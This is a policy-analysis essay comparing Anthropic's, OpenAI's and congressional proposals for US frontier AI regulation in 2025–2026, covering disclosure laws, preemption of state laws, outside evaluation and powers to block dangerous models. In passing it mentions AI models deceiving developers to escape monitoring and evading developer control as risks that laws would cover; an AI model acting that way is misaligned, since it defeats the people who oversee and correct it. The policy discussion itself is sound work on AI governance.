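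Amodei is right about most start-ups, because the law would exempt them. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year by October 2025, so the rules it asked for would certainly apply to it. It had more to gain against other large developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already published similar frameworks, but a large competitor without one would have to write one from scratch. Customers could then compare the documents, and Anthropic would probably do well, since the Future of Life Institute called its framework comparatively detailed. This commercial advantage is real but modest, and any disclosure law that worked would reward careful companies in the same way.

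The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a frontier model and still avoid SB 53's heaviest duties. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have covered such a laboratory through the spending test. In June, Anthropic (2026) again suggested covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and proposed a computing threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one in the state laws.

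### Why Amodei moved past disclosure

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the risks "are clearly here" and called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to a limited group in April 2026. The model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to a company summary also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei thought such models could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. He added that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after.

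For cyberattacks, the change follows fairly well from the original argument. Anthropic had said that governments should write stricter laws once a danger became concrete, and this one had. Amodei had also told Newsom in an August 2024 letter that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, but only if best practices were better established by then. Mythos made the danger clearer, but it did not show which precautions work. Anthropic's 2026 framework calls the discipline of evaluating AI "young" and concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

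The case is weaker for the other dangers. Amodei also wants the new powers to cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but a model's skill at finding software flaws is little evidence of what form those dangers will take. By the original argument, governments should still be collecting evidence about them. His further reason for acting now is that AI has come to move much faster than legislation. He compares governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If he is right, a legislature that waits for clear evidence of each danger will act too late.

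This is a good argument, but it also counts against having waited in the first place. Suppose a governor can sign a detailed bill today that has a 30% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A better-informed law would have an 80% chance, provided that it arrived in time (both numbers are invented). If the governor can't have both, waiting is better only when

chance that the later law arrives in time > 30% ÷ 80% = 37.5%

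Someone who thinks legislatures are very slow might well put the chance lower than that. The calculation leaves out the harm bad rules could do, which is a reason to wait, and the possibility of improving the first law later, which is a reason to sign. Given Anthropic's doubts about Congress, its case for starting with disclosure depended heavily on the states.

Events since April 2026 give some support to the idea that evidence leads to law. The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation, but CSIS reports that after Anthropic's Mythos, it briefly considered requiring developers to prove their most powerful models safe before release. It settled for a voluntary scheme. Disclosure laws contributed little to this partial success, because Anthropic was publishing system cards long before any state required them. The laws would have mattered more if a less open developer had built Mythos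 first.

Amodei's essay also explains the earlier position differently, saying that measures such as transparency laws and export controls were "not enough" but "felt like all that was possible". This explains the changes in Anthropic's requests better than uncertainty does. Anthropic asked for incentives in 2024, left them out in 2025 after Newsom's veto and Trump's return, and asked for binding rules in 2026, when officials had become more receptive. The explanation fits less well with Anthropic's public statements in July 2025, which described rigid government standards as harmful, not just politically impossible.

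Anthropic's dropped pause commitment arguably gives Amodei a stronger reason for binding rules than Mythos does, though his essay doesn't mention the commitment. Anthropic had decided that it should not stop alone while its competitors carried on. Williams and Freund argued that a company that believes this should, by its own logic, push harder for laws that bind everyone, and Anthropic did so three months later.

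## One federal law in place of state laws

In June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for binding safety rules. OpenAI wanted Congress to override the laws of California, New York and Illinois, while Anthropic wanted those laws to stay unless Congress passed something stronger.

A valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, so Congress can decide how much states may regulate. For example, it sets a minimum wage but lets states require employers to pay more, and it bars states from regulating air fares at all. AI companies that ask for preemption want states to stop regulating, as with air fares, rather than a federal minimum that states may exceed. Congress can explicitly bar state regulation. A court can also infer that Congress intended this if the federal rules cover a subject so fully that they seem to leave states nothing to add.

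### What would replace the state laws

A call for "one national standard" can mean very different things. It could mean replacing state laws with "essentially nothing", which is how the Institute for Law & AI describes the effect of the moratorium Congress nearly passed in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that restrict or regulate AI models and automated decisions, but spared laws that made AI easier to use. Its supporters cut the term from ten years to five before the Senate rejected the proposal.

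Congress could instead substitute a weak federal rule that is voluntary or requires less of developers than state laws do. President Trump's December 2025 order aimed for a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). The White House's March 2026 framework took the same approach. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), it urged Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability and not to create a new rulemaking agency, and the technology industry praised it.

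A demanding federal law would restrict developers at least as much as the strictest state law does. Senate negotiators were working on something similar in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft combined a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with preemption of state AI laws.

The companies' requests fall under these headings as follows.

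| Date | Company | Request | What would replace state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Preemption for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | A weak rule |
| March 2025 | Google | Preemption of state AI laws | A weak rule |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | One federal framework with a light touch | A weak rule |
| June 2025 | Google, Meta | The ten-year moratorium, through lobbyists | Nothing |
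| June 2025 | Anthropic | No moratorium, though a federal disclosure law could override the states | A binding but modest rule |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | California should accept EU or federal commitments as compliance | A weak rule |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | A national version of the three state laws, with federal testing, and then preemption | A demanding rule |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | No preemption without a rigorous federal law | A demanding rule |

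Google asked for federal preemption of state AI laws in its March 2025 submission to the White House's AI Action Plan. TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* describes preemption as a priority for both companies. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium on state AI laws.

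The moratorium would have removed the risk of a state holding Meta responsible for models it gives away. Four weeks after the Senate vote, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Under a moratorium, Meta alone would have decided how careful to be. Commercial interest explains its position better than the danger Zuckerberg described.

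Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a New York Times article in June 2025, Amodei wrote that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt for a technology that might change the world within two years, and warned that the country would end up with neither state laws nor a national policy. Opposing the bill was risky because it had a real chance of passing and the White House, a large potential customer, wanted it. Anthropic had less to lose from state disclosure laws than a company with no safety plan, but it could have stayed silent and let others defeat the moratorium. Its opposition is fairly good evidence that it wanted some government to be able to act.

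Amodei was open to preemption. He wrote that a federal disclosure law could supersede state laws, and said again that October that he preferred a uniform federal approach. At that point Anthropic and OpenAI differed mainly about what Congress should have to enact before overriding state laws.

### OpenAI's three offers

OpenAI made its first detailed offer on 13 March 2025, when its submission to the AI Action Plan proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership with the Commerce Department (Lehane, 2025). Companies that joined would keep the government informed about what their models could do. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. The proposal would not have required any company to take precautions.

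He justified this by citing 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. The only example he named of a state measure Congress should preempt was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. In March 2025 no state had a law of this kind in force, so OpenAI was asking for protection from laws that states might pass later.

By August 2025, California was close to passing its own AI safety law. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The effect would have been similar to preemption, though California would have given way by choice. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had an agreement with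 CAISI, so it would have complied with California's law from the first day without doing anything new.

The EU's code was the stricter alternative, because it is backed by a law with large fines. A CAISI agreement is voluntary and doesn't require a company to publish a safety plan or protect employees who report dangers. Because a developer could choose either, the CAISI agreement would have set the minimum standard. If a company had signed the EU's code and then ignored it, California would have had to wait for the EU to act.

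OpenAI had a reasonable point about duplication. A company shouldn't have to write three reports on the same test because three governments want different formats. California accepted a narrow form of this argument in the final SB 53, which allows the state to let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of its own.

By June 2026 OpenAI was offering much more. In the blueprint reproduced by Khan, the company asked Congress to write into national law the requirements shared by SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, including safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and yearly audits. It also asked for mandatory federal testing. It called the state requirements the foundation of a federal law, "not its endpoint". Once that law was in place, it said, Congress should preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States would keep authority over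 subjects such as the protection of young people, electricity and AI education.

OpenAI also publicly dropped an earlier request on liability. In 2025 it had asked for liability protections for companies that joined a voluntary scheme. Fifteen months later, in 2026, it wrote that the law should keep developers accountable for severe harms and give them no "blanket safe harbors", meaning exemptions from liability for any company that follows the rules. Khan notes that the blueprint states this only as a principle and doesn't say what a developer would have to do wrong or who could sue.

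### Lehane's explanation

OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism". States pass and refine a common set of rules, which Congress then adopts for the whole country. This gives OpenAI a reason to support similar state laws, because each one makes the federal law easier to write and harder to make much stricter.

*OpenAI's post-election power play* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Lehane attributes the growing urgency of OpenAI's requests to "rapidly advancing capabilities". It also reports that his team had been stockpiling proposals since August 2026 to release just after the November elections, when OpenAI expected Washington to be harsher. Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that a company can chase the moment or try "to inform the moment via the power of ideas". More capable models may explain why OpenAI wants stronger rules, but the election clearly influenced the timing of its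 requests.

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules*, compared Lehane's praise of state lawmaking with the aims of the super PAC that OpenAI's president helps to fund, which wants a national framework to override state laws. OpenAI had also asked California to toughen a state law it once fought. Stan concluded that these positions are consistent when considered with OpenAI's request for mandatory federal rules, because the constant is "who holds the pen", meaning who writes the rules. This is a little harsh, since every company that proposes a law hopes to influence the text. But preemption is the one request that OpenAI kept while it changed its position on voluntary rules and liability.

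That consistency fits a company that wants a single set of rules and has had to offer more for it as the states passed laws. Sincere fear could also explain why the offer improved, since AI had become more dangerous, but it explains less well why OpenAI wants the states to stop. A company worried mainly about catastrophe could ask Congress for a strong national minimum and let any state add to it. To justify barring additional state rules on safety grounds, OpenAI would have to show that they make a disaster more likely, or at least that they divert effort from preventing one.

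### Do the state laws conflict?

Supporters of a single federal law usually start by objecting to the "patchwork" of state rules. They argue that dealing with the differences between states takes developers time and money without making anyone safer, and that only Congress can remove those differences.

The three state laws differ little on frontier safety. They share their main thresholds and definitions, and differ mostly in their reporting deadlines and in Illinois's audit requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep current ownership filings with a state agency. No state forbids what another requires, so a company with at least $500 million in yearly revenue can obey all three with some extra paperwork, by reporting within 72 hours, hiring the auditor and filing the ownership forms.

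OpenAI similarly says in its blueprint that the states have reached "a meaningful consensus" with common requirements. It gives this consensus as the reason for a federal law, but the consensus also weakens the complaint about a patchwork. The states disagree much more about chatbots, children and automated hiring, and most of the 781 bills could not have been about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's blueprint explicitly leaves the protection of young people to the states, so it would remove the most uniform part of state AI law while keeping much of the variety.

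The argument is stronger when it concerns future state laws. A fourth state might require a licence before release, or order a change to a model that another state prohibits. Since developers seldom build separate models for each state, the strictest legislature could set policy for people who never voted for it. This is a serious democratic objection to good state laws as well as bad ones. It supports national rules once Congress is ready to write them, but not removing state laws while Congress is still deciding.

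Preemption can also create new disputes about which state laws it overrides. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on how people use or sell one. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a document from Trahan's office lists among the laws it would override a California law that makes developers summarise their training data and part of another on watermarks, neither of which is about catastrophic risks. A state law on chatbots might survive if it regulates how a company offers them to the public, but not if it requires the company to train them differently. Khan expects similar lawsuits over OpenAI's phrase "the same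 frontier safety risks" unless Congress defines it precisely.

### Weapons expertise and competition with China

Lehane told Newsom that federal bodies could carry out tests "that a state simply cannot do", because they have access to sensitive information and national security expertise. This is true of testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon, since a state employee can't compare the model's answers with classified designs.

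But the state laws don't require state employees to do that. A state attorney general doesn't need a security clearance to find out that a company failed to report a stolen model. The premise about expertise is a good argument for adding federal tests, but it justifies removing state laws only if the two conflict, and neither the submission nor the letter gives an example of a conflict.

The federal government's advantage is also partly still potential. Khan points out that using classified knowledge in AI testing would require clearances, data-sharing arrangements and interagency agreements that don't yet exist in usable form. She adds that the government would still need access to the models and knowledge of how they work, most of which the companies hold.

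OpenAI argues that state rules slow American developers, while Chinese developers are unlikely to obey those rules and are hard to punish. Because the American lead is small, it says, even a modest delay could let China overtake. In the March 2025 submission, Lehane described this as a form of arbitrage for China and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that the lead was narrowing. In August he asked Newsom to imagine California burdening its aerospace industry during the Space Race.

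The state laws probably don't slow developers much. Several leading developers published safety frameworks before SB 53 required it, and writing reports costs very little compared with buying chips. None of the three laws lets an official delay a release by months, which would slow developers more.

A bigger problem is that the argument applies equally to a federal law. Congress would also find it easier to punish OpenAI than DeepSeek, and a federal duty to test would cost an American company as much as the same duty in a state law. Competition with China is therefore a reason for light rules at both the state and federal levels. That fits the voluntary scheme OpenAI proposed in March 2025 fairly well, but it fits the binding rules of the 2026 blueprint much less well unless uniformity itself saves much time, which is unlikely because the state laws are similar.

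### The gap before the federal law works

Khan's main objection to OpenAI's blueprint is that state laws could end before the federal replacement is ready. Congress can override a state law in one sentence, but building an agency that can test frontier models takes years. If preemption takes effect when the president signs the bill, state duties end that day, while the federal government may still have no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement and no pool of qualified auditors. Until it has both, developers would have fewer legal duties than before, even though Congress had passed a stricter law.

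As a precedent, she cites a 2022 federal law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, the government had still not settled which incidents count. A similar delay would be very long in AI, where models improve within months.

OpenAI can answer that it asked for preemption only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", but that answer depends on what "in place" means. The blueprint delays mandatory testing until CAISI has the staff and skill to do it, though it sets no such condition for preemption. A generous reader would take the phrase to mean that states should keep their laws until the federal system works. A member of Congress could just as easily take it as a request to create the framework and preempt state laws in one bill, and let CAISI catch up.

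Some duties could become federal law immediately. Khan considers published safety frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblower protection the easiest to enact, because companies and states already have models for them. A careful bill could therefore end each state duty on the day its federal counterpart began, and keep the rest in force. Illinois's audits, for example, could continue until federal auditors were licensed and had a standard to audit against. Companies would face two overlapping systems for a few years, which is inconvenient, but a company that feared catastrophe should prefer that to a period with neither.

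The Great American AI Act deals with part of the problem. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within one year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate as well as whether it had followed the law. If the bill became law early in 2027, the first audits would be due at about the same time as Illinois's, provided the government licensed enough auditors in time. Preemption would lapse after three years, so states could resume their own regulation if the federal system had failed, though a legislature might find it hard to restart a programme after so long.

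In other respects, the draft is stronger than the state laws on some dangers and weaker on others. Unlike them, it would count deaths that a model causes over many incidents as a catastrophe. It would also make developers report a critical incident even if nobody had yet been hurt, and within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. But it would drop the duty to report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, one of the few early signs of misalignment that the state laws cover. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

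### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic set out its terms for preemption in its June 2026 framework:

- Congress should first enact a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal.
- It should then override only the functions it has chosen to take over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators.
- Courts should not infer any wider preemption, and should resolve doubts in favour of the states.
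- People should still be able to sue under state law, and obeying the federal rules should not protect a developer from liability.

Without a strong federal law, the states would keep all their powers. In October 2026 Anthropic published a draft bill of its own.

These terms are much stricter than the ones Amodei offered in June 2025, when he would have accepted a federal disclosure law in place of state laws. One reason is that he had come to think disclosure was inadequate. Another is that three states had since passed disclosure laws, so a similar federal law would have added little while stopping them from going further.

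The condition on lawsuits is the most telling, because a company that wanted protection from liability would have asked Congress to treat compliance as a defence. Anthropic asked Congress not to, which would leave it exposed to lawsuits along with every other developer. Its other conditions are less of a burden to it. If Congress does nothing, Anthropic remains under state laws that it supported and that largely match its own practice. Whatever it believes about the danger, it has less reason than OpenAI to want a federal law soon.

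Anthropic's terms also have gaps. Its framework presents a range of options for the power to block models and allows that legislators might start with a lighter one, so it isn't clear which measures count as the "strongest". It recommends a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and lists related reporting duties among those Congress might take over. A federal law that met Anthropic's standard could replace the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois with a longer one. Anthropic would also allow preemption once Congress "enacts" a rigorous regime, even if the regime isn't working yet, so Khan's objection applies here too. The damage would be smaller, though, because states would lose fewer powers and outside evaluation would begin within six months.

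### Congress in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of these versions. Republican lawmakers tried to revive the moratorium in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed. In June 2026, Jung argued that preemption would need a compromise between the parties, whatever the president ordered. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so neither party can usually pass one alone.

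Few people liked Obernolte and Trahan's compromise. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake". His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, urging her to oppose it. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance, the bill would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

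Talks on the stricter Senate draft had stalled by 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might fail to introduce a bill before the elections. A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

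Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes a debate among Senate Democrats after the elections about how to set limits on AI quickly in the next Congress, including a proposal for a special committee. They were still working on their plans in early December, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). VandeHei and Allen reported that the companies were preparing too, with OpenAI planning a more aggressive campaign for mandatory safeguards and Meta strengthening its ties with Democrats.

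Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. The New York and Illinois laws take effect two days earlier.

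## Outside testing and the power to block a model

To replace the state safety laws sensibly, Congress must decide what should happen when a test shows that a model is dangerous. The state laws leave that decision to the developer. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for compulsory outside testing, but OpenAI wanted developers to keep the final say over releases, while Anthropic wanted the government to have some power to block them. In July six members of the House introduced a bill that would give the Commerce Secretary this power. A confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices leaked in October, and AI safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

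### What each text would do

OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI test the most capable models before their public release, once it has enough staff and expertise. In the text that Khan reproduces, CAISI would assess what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide whether to release the model. Each test would have a legal deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

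Khan points out that this rule would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI can reasonably fear that an agency with no deadline would hold up a finished model for months, through neglect or spite, but a short extension would remove most of that risk. Automatic permission is also what a company would ask for if it mainly wanted freedom to release. The rule fits badly with the blueprint's own principle that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab".

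An outside firm would also audit each large developer every year to see whether it was following its own safety plan. CAISI-certified organisations would make periodic technical assessments of security, progress towards recursive self-improvement, and highly capable models in internal use. Khan asks why a country with roughly five frontier developers needs a new private industry to assess them, when government staff might do it sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. Developers would remain liable for severe harm, but a lawsuit could not undo the harm from an engineered plague.

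Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also publish a report on these risks every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, examine the company's most capable models, question the company and publish a review. The company could protect trade secrets but could not otherwise stop the evaluator from making its concerns public.

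Anthropic offered Congress a framework with several options for letting a government agency block models, and its strength would depend on which ones Congress picked. The agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, hired an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Remedies would range from fines to a ban on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to seek these remedies in court, or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

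The House bill, the FRONTIER Act, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and grew out of the draft Great American AI Act, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its toughest rules apply to developers that, with their affiliates, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. All four companies probably qualify, xAI through SpaceX. A newer laboratory that had spent $9 billion would avoid those rules but would still have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year.

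The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the biggest developers to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Gary Marcus recommended a similar test, based on the one for medicines, to senators in 2023. The evaluator would report at least every six months, sending its findings to Commerce and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not soften them first. Commerce could revoke the evaluator's licence if models it had passed turned out to be unsafe. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, likes this design because evaluators could keep improving their methods instead of following one fixed in law.

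The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Defying such an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison, according to another tracker, PRIA. A serious weakness of the bill is that Commerce could raise its thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. As the computing power needed for a given capability falls, dangerous models could fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

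Anthropic's October draft became public after Politico obtained it. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank. The draft does not name Anthropic, but the company confirmed that it was circulating it, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026).

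The draft would require an outside evaluation every 180 days. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a federal court in Washington to block the model, and the court could suspend it for an initial 45 days.

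| | OpenAI's blueprint (June) | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI before release; certified assessors periodically | Independent evaluators, regularly | Licensed evaluators, reporting at least every six months | Registered evaluators, every 180 days |
| Power to block | None | Several options | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary | Court order, for an initial 45 days |
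| Grounds for blocking | None | Significant catastrophic risk despite safeguards, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Models used only inside the company | Periodic assessments | Risk reports, if a model is substantially riskier than those on sale | Evaluations, quarterly risk summaries and emergency orders | Rules on containment and automated research; orders can cover use as well as release |

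### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose an evaluator finishes testing a model ten days before its planned release and finds that it gives an amateur serious help in making a lethal virus, and that users can easily get around the safeguards. Suppose also that the relevant law has been in force for years and everyone is ready to apply it.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the model, report its finding to the developer, and recommend changes such as stronger filters. The developer could still release the model on schedule if it published the finding and explained its decision, and CAISI could not block the release however strong its evidence was. In practice, few companies would sell a model under an official warning that it helps terrorists, because customers and politicians would react. That pressure would be much weaker if the finding were ambiguous. If CAISI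 ran out of time halfway through its evaluation, the developer could release the model without having any finding to explain.

Under Anthropic's June framework, the evaluator would publish its concerns, and the agency could treat a finding of significant risk as grounds to act. If Congress chose the strongest options, the agency could impose a ban directly. If Congress required court enforcement instead, the agency would have to sue first, though in an emergency it might be allowed a temporary ban that lapsed after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework calls for evaluators to examine models "regularly", not before each release, and refers to the risk that models pose "as deployed". Read strictly, this wording might make the agency wait until a model was on sale. Legislators could fix this by adding a sentence, but it is an odd gap in a proposal that Khan compares to the Federal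 Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would receive the finding as soon as the evaluator reported it, and the Secretary could issue an order before the release date. The standard of proof is fairly low. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. The Secretary would therefore have to show that the danger was near, but not that an attack was about to happen. However, help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", so the developer could argue that its model had only collected what a determined reader could find in journals. The Secretary also would not be required to issue an order, so a developer with friends in the administration might escape one.

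Under the October draft, an evaluator that considered the risk imminent would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell Commerce. Commerce would then have about a week before the release to go to court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Commerce would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to either Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

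Much would then depend on how the judge interpreted "imminent". Amodei considers a biological attack a serious risk over several years, but thinks one is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes possible. A judge could accept this and still conclude that the risk was not imminent. Anthropic's draft is therefore a poor fit for the danger its chief executive describes.

The size of the possible harm makes the problem worse. Suppose releasing the model creates a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people (both numbers are invented). Over a 45-day suspension, the expected number of deaths prevented is

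100,000 × 1% × (45 ÷ 365) ≈ 123

Most people would consider that worth a six-week delay. But the chance of an attack in those six weeks is only about one in 800, so a judge deciding whether a disaster was about to happen would probably say no.

### From the June framework to the October draft

According to Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". The draft's clauses only partly match those in the framework.

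| Clause | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | More than 10^25 operations, with a $500 million revenue test |
| Evaluators' qualifications | Government to set standards, explore licences and perhaps rate evaluators | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Evaluators' pay | Preferably from government or a common industry fund | The developer may pay |
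| Evaluator's duty to warn the government | No deadline | 72 hours, if the risk is imminent |
| Grounds for blocking | Significant risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Imminent risk above a fixed level of harm |
| Weight of the evaluator's finding | Enough for the agency to seek a remedy | Commerce must make its own case as well |
| Role of the courts | Optional, with provisional bans allowed in emergencies | No block without a court order |
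| Later changes | Yearly review of who is covered; possible new rules | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State laws | Congress may override only specific functions, and only with a strong federal law | Congress overrides state rules on disclosure, incidents and evaluation, and state powers to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The deadline for warning the government improves on the framework. Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, also thinks the draft handles company security, containment failures and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had already listed court enforcement as an option in June, so including it in the draft was not a reversal. But the draft mostly uses the framework's options for blocking models that are easiest on developers.

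Charlie Bullock of LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, objected most to the evaluators. He argued that without standards or licences, they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". In June, Anthropic had called the same danger "evaluator shopping" and suggested that the government assign evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. Payment by the developer is a weaker objection on its own, since the FRONTIER Act also allows it for yearly audits. A licensed evaluator could at least lose its licence for passing an unsafe model.

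Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required judges to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. A sensible judge would consider both, since Commerce's whole case would be about the second, but the omission would give the developer's lawyers a useful argument.

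Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model, because states could no longer suspend one over catastrophic risk. No state has a law made for that purpose, so the draft would immediately remove only whatever general powers state courts might have used. The bigger loss is that states could not pass such a law later. Commerce could not write new standards either, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding state safety rules should at least be able to evolve.

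Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. He defended the court-order requirement as protection against abuse, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He said the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider it.

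The last answer is weaker than it looks because California uses that threshold to decide which dangers a company must write about and report. A level of harm that makes sense for requiring disclosure may be much too high a condition for stopping a model in an emergency.

Cimino compared the blocking power to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace law lets the government obtain a temporary order without notifying the employer, so the comparison supports a faster power than the one Anthropic drafted. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards. By his account, the US government had in practice already done this to Anthropic's Fable 5, using improvised means that damaged relations with allies. If so, a formal power with a quick appeal would protect developers as well as the public.

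That history also helps to explain the draft. Hashim reads it as the work of a company that wanted to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Such a company would want a judge between itself and the Commerce Secretary, and might not want Commerce to choose its evaluators or write new rules. These fears are reasonable, and they explain more of the draft than a wish to avoid regulation. But they don't explain why the draft requires the risk to be imminent, why it doesn't mention the harm of leaving a model on sale, or why Anthropic didn't have an independent panel license the evaluators, which would have kept the choice away from political appointees.

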